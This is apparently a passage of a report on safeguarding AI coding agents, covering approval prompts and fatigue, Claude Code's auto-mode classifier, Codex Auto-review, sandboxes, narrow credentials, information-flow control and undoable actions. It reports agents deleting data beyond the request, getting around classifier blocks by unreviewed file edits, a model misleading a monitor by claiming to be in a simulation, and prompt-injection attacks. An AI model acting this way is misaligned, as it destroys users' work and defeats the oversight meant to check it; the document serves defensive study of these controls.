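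Written rules also fail when a call's effect isn't clear from its text. The command `python cleanup.py` might delete temporary files or an entire project, depending on the script's contents. Tether therefore runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system, and holds back network traffic. It makes the changes permanent only if the policy allows them.

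On two benchmarks of coding agents, Tether blocked every attack within its scope, with false positive rates of 2.3% and 5.0%. It cannot trace what happens inside a database or a background service, so it can only block interactions with them entirely. Its scope also excludes attacks whose harm lies in the meaning of what the agent does, such as putting a false figure in a report it is allowed to edit, because this breaks no rule about files or networks.

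Finally, whether a tool call should be blocked may depend on what the user meant. If a user asks an agent to tidy a project folder, deleting old drafts might help or might destroy months of work. The command and the history are the same in both cases. Progent cannot resolve this by generating a policy from the request, because the request is ambiguous. A rule could require confirmation for every deletion, but then the user would also have to approve the removal of each temporary file.

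## Letting a person or a model approve each action

A written rule cannot work out what a user meant, but the harness can pause, show the user the proposed action and run it only if the user agrees. Claude Code used to do this by default for every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. That document announced an alternative in March 2026, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place. OpenAI introduced something similar a month later.

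### Approval prompts and approval fatigue

A user may know things that no program can look up, such as which of two similarly named folders holds the only copy of a year's work. That knowledge helps only if the approval prompt makes the action's effect clear and the user reads the prompt.

Most approval prompts in commercial agents show only the raw command on a single line, according to the survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). That command may run a script that the user has not read or, like the PocketOS request, name a volume only by its identifier. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, uninformative prompts contributed to the damage.

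In about 80 more of the reports, users had switched the prompts off because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of them in a session. People who answer that many prompts tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because nearly all the prompts are probably for harmless actions, which a perfect reviewer would also approve. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which suggests that they read plans more carefully, but people also reject plans that are poor rather than dangerous.

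Users' settings are clearer evidence that the prompts annoy them. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered every Python or Node program, which is almost the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off.

OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of internal users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, allowed any command beginning with `python`. One user had permanently approved a command that starts a second copy of Codex with no approval checks.

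### How auto mode decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, a model called the classifier reviews actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, also from March 2026, gives the example of a user who asks the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project, and they can exist on the user's own machine or on a server that colleagues share. The agent lists the branches on the server, picks out those that match a pattern and issues a command to delete them. Auto mode handles a proposed action like this:

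1. Claude Code applies its allow-list. Tools that only read or search can run immediately, and so can actions that the user's own narrow rules allow. Auto mode ignores very broad rules, such as one allowing all Python programs, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, on the grounds that the user can inspect them later through version control. The branch deletion is a shell command, so it goes on to the classifier.
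3. The classifier first acts as a fast filter. It answers only yes or no, with an instruction to block if in doubt. Most actions pass and run.
4. If the filter objects, the classifier takes a second look at the same material and reasons step by step. It compares the action with more than 20 rules about what to block, then with a list of exceptions, then with what the user authorised. It should block this deletion, because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.
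5. The agent receives the denial and an instruction to find a safer approach instead of a way round the block. It might delete only the local branches, or ask the user which ones to remove.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands the decision back to the user.

The last step works only if someone is there to answer. In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run that reached either limit. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation as of late November 2026, Claude Code now lets such a run continue but still blocks the action. An unattended agent can therefore make more attempts to find an action the classifier will accept.

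The user can tighten or loosen the check in conversation. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier should block any attempt to upload code, even if its standard rules allow it. To clear a block, the user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch whose history the agent would overwrite. These instructions exist only in the conversation, and Claude Code may lose them when it shortens a long session, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any limit that must always hold.

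### Why the classifier does not see the agent's explanations

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. Anthropic leaves out the explanations because the agent might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that a file belongs to the user. The offline monitor made this kind of mistake when it accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation.

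Leaving tool results out of the classifier's input protects the classifier from prompt injection. The agent still reads them, but a separate program scans them first and adds a warning to anything suspicious. An attacker would therefore have to get planted text past the scan and then use it to make the agent request an action that the classifier approves without seeing that text.

Anthropic tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs on its collection of overeager actions. Adding the agent's explanations and the tool results made the classifier perform worse. With the tool calls alone, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

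The disadvantage is that the classifier can't check facts that appear only in tool results. If the agent wants to cancel job `abc123`, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Claude Code now supplies one such fact itself. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, it checks whether the project contains any and tells the classifier, so the classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's account.

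### The error rates from March 2026

Anthropic measured the classifier's errors on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic's staff | False positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | False negative rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | False negative rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

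Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, of which 10 are dangerous. At the rates for real actions, the two stages together would stop about eight of the 10 dangerous calls and block about 40 harmless ones, so only about one block in six would be correct.

The fast filter alone would stop about nine of the dangerous calls but also block about 850 harmless ones. The second look avoids about 800 of those false alarms but lets through roughly one more dangerous call.

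False alarms matter less here than with a human reviewer, because the agent usually tries another approach. But if a million calls contained the same share of dangerous ones, about 170 dangerous calls would get through.

The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions, a sample consistent with a true rate between about 9% and 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any overeager actions that nobody noticed.

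In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no wording that helped more than it hurt.

In March, Anthropic described auto mode as better for people who had switched off all the prompts, but arguably worse for those who reviewed every action carefully. By August, it had evidence that few people review actions that carefully.

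### People and the classifier on the same commands

For its August article, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was of interest. In each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

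The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while they refused only six that it allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

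Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the classifier alone. To stop those six extra commands, the testers would have had to answer every prompt. They refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

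Letting people overrule the classifier could make things worse. If they had approved its 937 blocked commands at the same rate as they approved the prompts in the study, 800 would have run. They would probably have been more careful if told that a classifier had blocked the command, but the study did not test this.

The testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a likely cause, although testers who got through that many prompts may also have been hastier to begin with.

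If attention does fall like this, sending a person more actions to review can make the system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion by modelling a reviewer who tires. A rough calculation with the testers' rates shows how. Suppose an agent proposes 10 dangerous actions. One filter sends the reviewer 40 prompts that include eight of them, and the reviewer, still fairly fresh, refuses 17% of the eight, or 1.4 on average. Another filter sends 400 prompts that include all 10, spread evenly. If the refusal rate falls from 17% to 5% after the first 50 prompts, the reviewer refuses only about 0.7 of the 10 on average.

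#### How far the study can be trusted

Anthropic makes the product that did well in this study. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose. A developer whose customer database is at risk might read the prompts more carefully, but might also be more tired or under more pressure to finish.

The planted commands probably favoured the classifier, because they were clearly dangerous and unrelated to the tester's task. Real overeager actions usually look like a reasonable next step, and in March the classifier had missed more of those than of the synthetic leaks. The August study also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused.

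In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary with the same title as Anthropic's article, Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts do not produce safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. Willison also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Unlike the experiment, these sessions involved real projects. However, a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

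Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Its miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and it also missed fewer of the attacks that Anthropic had never had access to.

### When the request leaves the limits unclear

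Auto mode did much worse in an independent test with deliberately ambiguous requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, delete stored files or remove branches. In one case, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". The agent may cancel `job-dev-4812-a` but must leave `job-dev-4812-s` alone.

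The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected at least one target outside the permitted set. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, a false negative rate of 81.0%. It also blocked 19.8% of the permitted actions. The agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% without any permission checks, so auto mode made little difference.

The classifier never saw the actions behind 51 of the 115 misses. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the project file that listed them, and auto mode allows such edits without review. The classifier also allowed 70.3% of the harmful actions it did review.

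Ji and colleagues stress that their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work, while AmPermBench deliberately places permitted and forbidden targets side by side. More than half of the agent's actions in the test were forbidden, which would be very unusual in normal use.

A later study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), found another reason for the gap. It tested newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and a third agent, Qwen Code, on the AmPermBench tasks. The agents' checkers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the out-of-scope actions respectively, and none blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

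However, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a limit that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the earlier tool results. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets without specifying whose files. Under the benchmark's answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files.

Yang and colleagues then added the missing limits to the requests and had the checkers judge the same actions again. One added statement allowed the agent to delete only files in the development area that belonged to a user called alex and a component called auth. Both kinds of error fell:

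| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The "before" figures differ slightly from those in the first test because a model, unlike a written rule, can judge the same action differently from one attempt to the next. Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three attempts.

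A stronger model did not make up for a lack of clear limits. It did not reduce the misses for Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to one, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused all 197 second-stage requests. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so the number of harmless actions it blocked in a separate set of 224 rose from 23 to 134.

The missing limits only partly explain the classifier's errors. In March, Anthropic gave cleaning up branches as an example of a request too vague to authorise a mass deletion, and it instructs the classifier to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised. Yet in the test by Ji and colleagues, the classifier allowed 17 of 22 out-of-scope branch deletions. A checker that followed those instructions strictly would have blocked more of these deletions, but also more of the ones the user wanted.

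Nobody has tested people on AmPermBench, so the 81% result doesn't establish whether the classifier is worse than a human reviewer. The user who made the request would have the advantage of knowing its unstated limits, but would still have to notice a one-letter error in a job's name.

Yang and colleagues also measured how hiding tool results affects checking. They gave nine models the same checking procedure and included the limits in the requests. The models missed 60% of the out-of-scope job cancellations without tool results, because a command that contains only a job number does not show who owns the job, and 4% with them. Attackers could plant instructions in tool results, but the comparison did not include such attacks.

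Stating the limits helped the agents even more than it helped the checkers. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits in the request, none proposed an out-of-scope action. These limits came from the answer key and were complete, while a real user would probably forget some.

### A live classifier that ends the run

After auto mode blocks an action, the agent can continue and try something else. The live blocking monitor that Anthropic added to its own evaluations after the July 2026 incidents is also a classifier, but a block from it ends the whole task.

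Ending the task makes sense in a security evaluation because the agent's job is to get past obstacles, and it may treat a block as another one, as Mythos 5 often did in the replays. A false alarm also wastes only one test run there, whereas a developer who lost hours of an agent's work to one might well turn the check off.

Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks while it built a similar classifier for them. A model that loses rewards during training whenever the classifier stops it could learn to disguise its actions, so Anthropic modified the classifier to avoid encouraging this. By 31 August most training had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed manual review or an updated classifier.

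### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's Codex runs most actions inside a sandbox. By default, the agent can read files, change those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it has no network access. To do anything outside these limits, it has to ask for approval. With Auto-review turned on, a separate Codex agent answers the request instead of the user.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three it stopped to ask the user, who therefore had three interruptions instead of 720.

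Codex's reviewer receives more information than Claude Code's classifier does. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, it receives tool results and the messages that the agent shows to the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run its own read-only checks. After a denial, the agent must choose a materially safer approach or ask the user. Codex stops the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews.

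In tests by Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had already approved. This suggests that it rarely blocks actions users would allow, but it is poor evidence of safety if users approve almost anything. The reviewer also denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, a false negative rate of 9.7%. Auto mode's rate was higher, at 17%, but the two are not directly comparable because the companies used different tests, and Anthropic's 52 cases were real.

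The reviewer considers both how much damage an action could do and whether the user authorised it, so it can approve an action that it has rated as poorly authorised. In one run by Yang and colleagues with explicit limits, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky. It approved 16 of them, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible.

For its August article, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to compare the two products on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, with 10 attempts at each. Attacks on Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time without Auto-review and 5.83% with it, so the reviewer seems to have prevented about two-thirds of the successful attacks. OpenAI has updated Auto-review since then.

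None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% had succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The test is therefore good evidence that the models resist these attacks, but little evidence of how well the classifier works.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that both people and automated attackers have misled Auto-review into approving commands, and that it offers no guarantee against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Auto-review also checks only requests to leave the sandbox, so it never receives a command that deletes the wrong files in a folder the agent is allowed to change.

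## Where the check sits and what confines the actions it does not see

Even an accurate reviewer can judge only the actions that reach it. In AmPermBench, nearly half of the harmful actions that auto mode let through never reached its classifier. An operator can place a check where it covers more of the agent's actions, and can limit the damage from actions that still bypass it.

### The reference monitor

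The US Air Force had a similar problem in the early 1970s. It wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would write and run their own programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended building such computers around a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor compares the attempt with a list of what that user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

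- **It is always invoked.** If some programs can run without it, their authors have to make those programs as trustworthy as the monitor itself.
- **It is tamper-proof.** Otherwise a program could change the monitor and then do as it liked.
- **It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.** Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer whose hardware checked memory accesses to keep each program within its own area. The hardware suspended this check for most of the operating system's work, including work done for a user's program, so it was not always invoked. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor would not have helped, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

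*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's standing instructions meet none of the three requirements. Ordinary software can do better. *Agenra* (2026) describes a tool-call monitor whose core has machine-checked proofs, but the proofs do not cover the facts that the rest of the system supplies. If a company directory contains the wrong address, the monitor can follow its rule correctly and still let a message go to the wrong person.

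### Gateway, harness and kernel

Operators usually put the check in a gateway, in the harness or in the operating system's kernel. A gateway is a separate program between the harness and its tool servers. A check in the harness runs just before the harness carries out a tool call. A check in the kernel runs when a program asks to open a file, start another program or connect to a network.

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, compare the information available in each place. Suppose an agent reads the file `/data/r.txt`:

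| Place | What the check can inspect | What it receives in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Content and headers of the requests that pass through it | A request for `read_file` with the path `/data/r.txt` |
| Harness | Tool name, arguments and the session so far | The same tool and path, plus the turn in the session |
| Kernel | File paths, network addresses and which process started which | A process opening `/data/r.txt` |

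A kernel check can apply a rule to a script that the agent wrote an hour ago, which a check on tool calls may not cover. But it has little information about what an action means. It could not have distinguished the PocketOS deletion from any other request to Railway by the network connection alone. It also receives events from programs unrelated to the agent, and it has to run on the agent's machine.

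In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this lack of meaning matters. They found 1,361 policies in the instruction files that 64 popular software projects provide for agents. Software could check 83% of these policies by observing files, commands or connections, but only 26% of those checkable policies named everything a program would need to enforce them. The rest depended on the project or the current task. For example, to enforce "run the full test suite before committing", the kernel needs to know which command runs the tests.

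Zheng and colleagues' ActPlane system lets the agent fill in such details, because the agent has usually read the project. The kernel then enforces the resulting rules. The agent can add restrictions but cannot weaken any rule that the operator loaded before the agent started. A hijacked agent could write no rules, so the rules that agents write only help against honest mistakes.

ActPlane slowed agents' work by 1.9% and slowed a much heavier job, compiling an operating system kernel, by up to 8.4%. In a test with 361 personal-assistant tasks, a model wrote safety rules before each task, and the rules prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without them.

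### What guardscope derived and what it measured

Toyoda and colleagues listed 15 routes by which a model's decision can lead to an effect, and eight designs for checking an agent's actions. They then worked out which routes each design would check:

| Design | Routes always checked |
|---|---|
| No check | 0 |
| Gateway for tool servers reached over HTTP, the web's protocol | 1 |
| The same gateway, with direct network access blocked | 1, and 1 more blocked |
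| Gateway for all tool servers, with direct network access blocked | 3, and 1 more blocked |
| Harness permissions | 5 |
| Harness permissions plus a gateway | 5 |
| Policy engine inside the harness | 5 |
| Kernel | 13 |

A few other routes are checked only if the operator connects the parts correctly. Adding a gateway to harness permissions gives the operator more information about calls that the harness already checks, but covers no new routes. Five of the 15 routes bypass every design except the kernel one. The kernel design misses one route that the harness covers, so the two complement each other.

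These figures come from analysis and count every route equally, although an agent may use one route constantly and another never. The list of routes may also be incomplete. Toyoda and colleagues compiled it in discussion with two AI models, which is a reasonable way to find omissions but cannot prove that none remain.

The measurements covered only four of the 15 routes. Toyoda and colleagues replayed the same 15 test actions for every design, with no model involved, while a separate sensor in the kernel recorded what actually happened. For the gateway and harness designs, the results on those four routes matched the analysis.

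ActPlane, which represented the kernel design in the test, evaluated seven of the 15 actions, allowing six and blocking one. The eight it did not evaluate included all seven tool calls. A kernel control can check a route only if it has code attached to the right kind of event. Thirteen routes is therefore an upper limit for kernel controls in general, and ActPlane fell well short of it.

Harness permissions plus a gateway also evaluated seven of the 15 actions, namely the seven tool calls. ActPlane evaluated seven of the other eight. Together they would have evaluated 14 if neither interfered with the other, but Toyoda and colleagues did not test that combination.

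The study measured whether an action reached a check, not whether the check made the right decision, so a badly written rule in the kernel would still count as coverage. Most products Toyoda and colleagues classified use the designs with narrower coverage. Gateways were the largest group, and ActPlane was the only product they found that enforces an agent's policies in the kernel.

### Sandboxes and blocked networks

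Confinement limits the damage when a check errs or never receives an action, and it can also force actions through a check. In *Kairos* (2026), the agent runs in an isolated environment that connects to the outside only through the monitor, so the monitor's coverage does not depend on which tool the agent uses.

A sandbox uses the operating system to restrict a program and everything that the program starts. Claude Code's sandbox limits the agent to certain folders and approved servers. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why the sandbox needs both limits. A hijacked agent could send out the user's private keys if the network were open, and if it had unrestricted access to files, it could escape the sandbox and then reach the network.

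In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because the agent can do more inside the boundary without asking. With fewer prompts, a user could give each one more attention.

A sandbox does not check what the agent does inside it or what permitted traffic contains. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that allows email, which an agent could still use to send confidential data. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs after broadly similar failures, some involving permitted connections.

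Blocking the network makes an agent much less useful, because the agent cannot look up documentation, install a missing package or test its work against a live service. The operator can approve particular servers, but somebody has to maintain the list and consider what each server would accept from the agent.

The sandbox also needs upkeep. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox on Linux relies on separate software packages, and a filter that blocks one type of local connection is optional. Two machines with the sandbox turned on can therefore enforce different limits.

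### Narrow and short-lived credentials

A sandbox on the user's machine cannot control what a remote service does with a request the sandbox lets through, but the credential sent with the request can limit it. If the token in the PocketOS case had worked only for managing web domains, Railway would have refused the deletion.

An expiry date also limits how long a credential works. If that token had expired when Crane finished the job the token was made for, it would not have worked when the agent found it. But expiry gives no protection while the token is still valid.

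An operator can also keep credentials out of the agent's reach. The web version of Claude Code runs in a sandbox that does not contain the user's main git credentials. When the agent uploads code, a program outside the sandbox checks the destination branch before adding the credential.

The narrowest permission covers a single call. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that needs a manager's approval for a refund. The approval applies only to the exact call that the manager reviewed, and the agent can use it once. If the agent changes the amount or the recipient, it needs a new approval.

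Narrow credentials take work to issue and renew, and a long job may fail halfway through when one expires. The service also has to offer suitable permissions, which Railway did not. Requiring a person to approve every call leads to approval fatigue again.

### Tracking where data came from

An agent may need to read private files and also send email, so an operator cannot always remove either ability. Information-flow control instead restricts where each piece of data can go and which data can influence an action.

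*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft. FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any of the sources is, and only people who may read every source may read it. For example, if Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

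Before each tool call, FIDES applies rules such as these:

- The agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced its choice of action.
- The agent may send information only to people who are allowed to read it.

These rules would cripple an ordinary agent. As in Tether, the label would spread to everything the model wrote later, so after one email from an outsider, FIDES would block every payment. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the model that chooses the actions. Suppose a user asks for a summary of three emails and wants it sent to a colleague:

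1. The agent fetches the emails. FIDES stores their text in a variable and gives the main model only the variable's name.
2. The main model asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the contents of the variable. FIDES stores the summary in another variable.
3. The main model requests a message to the colleague that contains the second variable. FIDES checks the labels, inserts the summary and sends the message.

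An instruction planted in an email could still corrupt the summary, but it could not change the recipient or trigger another tool call, because the main model never reads it.

CaMeL, another design from 2025, also separates the two models. The main model writes a plan based only on the user's request, and a special interpreter runs the plan and checks each tool call (*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, 2025). Each value in the plan carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it (*SPA*, 2026). CaMeL fixes the whole plan before the agent reads any outside data, whereas FIDES chooses one action at a time.

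#### How much function the labels cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

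Label checks reduced the number of successful attacks against the ordinary agent from 152 to zero, and no attack succeeded against FIDES with the checks on. But they also lowered the ordinary agent's average completion rate across the four settings from 84% to 42%. The rate for FIDES with the checks was 50%. Many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent. The model caused some other failures. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with OpenAI's o1, which handled the variables better.

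The perfect security result somewhat overstates the protection an operator would get. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every type of field that the benchmark's attacks used, but an operator does not know in advance which fields an attacker will use.

Labels also do little to prevent an agent's own mistakes. If PocketOS's files had counted as trusted, FIDES would probably have allowed the deletion, since no outsider had influenced the agent's decision.

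#### Later results

CaMeL's fixed plan seriously limits an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the main model write a branch for each situation it might encounter. The plans contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with five and four for AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance that leading models achieve without this restriction. Even with a fixed plan, an agent can take the wrong branch, because that choice still depends on what appears on the screen.

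In APPA, Kravchenko and colleagues tried to reduce the drawbacks of labels that only become stricter during a run. The agent can read an untrusted page in a temporary copy of the conversation, which can return only values in a format fixed beforehand, such as a ticket number and a severity level. These values may be false but cannot contain free text with new instructions. When APPA blocks a call, the agent also receives a description of what would make the call acceptable.

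On 20 simulated office workflows, APPA completed 87–91% of tasks, depending on the model and prompt, and no attack succeeded. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the completion rate fell to 56.5% without the temporary copies and to 35.0% without the advice after a block. Security did not change in either case. Much of the drop in task completion under label checks may therefore occur because agents have no permitted way to continue.

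Two FIDES configurations completed only 36–46% of these tasks and let 26–35% of attacks through. However, Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the FIDES policies themselves and left out several rules that the workflows needed, such as those on the order of steps, so the comparison is weak evidence against FIDES in general.

They did not use AgentDojo, because leading models now resist its attacks without any defence. FIDES's success on that benchmark with GPT-4o is therefore weak evidence of how much protection it would add to a current model.

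Tracking data also costs money. *SPIDES* (2026) applies the method to web browsing, where a task cost $0.37–1.42, compared with $0.17–0.66 for an unprotected agent. Much of the extra cost comes from calls to a second model.

Another problem is label creep, in which an output inherits labels from inputs that did not affect it. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs affected the output and drops the labels of the others. None of 34 attack calls got past a policy that used the reduced labels, but 34 calls are too few to rule out a miss rate of several per cent.

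Dividing a job among several agents can also stop labels from spreading. However, *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that the number of connections to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents. Five agents that can all message one another have 20 one-way connections, and ten have 90. Giving only a few agents the sensitive tools can reduce the loss of function.

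### Testing confinement on the running system

A configuration file describes the limits an operator intended, which may differ from the limits in force. In the evaluations Anthropic reviewed in July 2026, everyone involved believed the models had no internet access.

Toyoda and colleagues guarded against this kind of error in their experiment. Before each run, they attempted an action that the policy had to block, and they went ahead only if the check blocked it and logged the decision. They also found that ActPlane would not load on two of the kernel versions they tried, so an operator who updates the operating system could lose a control that had been working.

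Reading the documentation is not enough either. Li and colleagues first judged the protections in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI from documentation and source code. They then ran the products to test 25 mechanisms that the documentation could not settle. The tests confirmed 16 of their judgements, refined seven and overturned two.

An operator can run similar tests from inside the agent's environment, using the agent's own credentials. The tests should attempt harmless versions of the forbidden actions, such as contacting a server the operator owns, writing an empty file outside the project folder or deleting an empty volume in a disposable account. The last test would have shown that Crane's token for web domains could also delete volumes. The operator should repeat the tests after any change to the harness, the operating system or the credentials.

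Passing such tests shows only that the limits held against the actions tried. Anderson made the same point about the "tiger teams" that tested computer security by trying to break in. If a team failed, the system's security was still unknown, though as of 1972 Anderson knew of no team that had failed.

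## Undoing, delaying or replacing an action

Checking every action in advance takes time and still lets some dangerous actions through. If the operator can undo an action, letting the agent proceed and reviewing the result afterward may be more efficient.

### The case for reviewing results

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argued that people should often validate an agent's actions after they run. To approve a command in advance, a person has to work out what it will do from code that is hard to read. Afterwards, they can look at what it did. One review can also cover many actions. A user who asked an agent to tidy a folder can look through it once and restore any files the agent shouldn't have removed.

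The argument is stronger now than in 2024, because the testers in Anthropic's August 2026 study approved 86% of the dangerous commands they were shown.

GoEX is a program that runs an agent's actions and tries to make them reversible in one of two ways. In the first, a language model writes a command to undo each action, and GoEX tests that command on a small copy of the files or database. This works with many systems, but the model may write the wrong command. In the second, a database or version-control system keeps the old state and restores it on request. This is more reliable but slower, and other users of the database may have to wait until someone accepts or rejects the change.

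GoEX limits the damage from irreversible actions by restricting which accounts the agent can use. A user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but deny the agent access to their bank account.

Patil and colleagues did not measure how often recovery worked. They also accept that results sometimes do not show whether work was done properly. An audit report, for example, can look fine even if the auditor skipped half the checks, so it may be better to review the process.

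### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes actions by how far a later step can repair them:

| Class | Example | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Restore the copy exactly |
| Compensable | Booking a hotel room | Cancel the room and pay a fee |
| Irreversible | Emailing a customer list to an outsider | None, because the outsider has the list |

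The same action can belong to different classes in different settings. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three browsers lost text in a box with formatting.

Waghmare and Sufi also sorted 536 tools from 20 tool servers into five classes. They judged that 333 change nothing. Of the other 203, they rated 115 (57%) as irreversible and only 31 as fully restorable. These ratings are drafts. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 with AI help, 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a class that is harder to undo. The count also doesn't measure how often agents use each tool, and a coding agent may spend most of its time on edits that are easy to reverse.

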